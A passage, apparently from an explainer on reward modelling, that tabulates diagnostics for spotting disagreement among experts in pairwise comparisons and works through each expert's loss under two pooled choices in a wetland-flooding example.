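| Repeated judgments of pairs that split almost evenly | Each expert wavers | Each expert is steady, but they oppose one another |
| Spread of experts' scores for each outcome | It is similar for all outcomes | It is much wider for some outcomes |
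| The ranking without each expert in turn | The top outcomes stay the same | Removing one person changes them |
| The ranking after removing or duplicating some outcomes | The order of the others holds | Their order changes |
| How often each kind of outcome appears in the comparisons and in the system's output | The frequencies are similar | They differ by a large factor |
| The ranking under several reasonable scales | The same outcome wins | The winner depends on the scale |

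Repeated judgments from the same expert are especially informative. Ten from each of the five experts would reveal the conflict over plan x. If the judgments weren't labeled by expert, it would take about 1,200 comparisons just to show that the plan's 53% share differs from an even split.

Once a developer has estimated each expert's values, they can easily calculate how much each expert loses from a pooled choice. The loss is the value the expert gives their favourite outcome minus the value they give the outcome that the pooled reward selects. In the wetland case, under plan x three experts lose nothing and the other two lose the full range of their own scales. Under plan y, the three lose a tenth of their scales and the two lose nothing. Calculating these losses doesn't require deciding how to add one expert's values to another's, and the panel can look at them before anyone floods the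 wetland.
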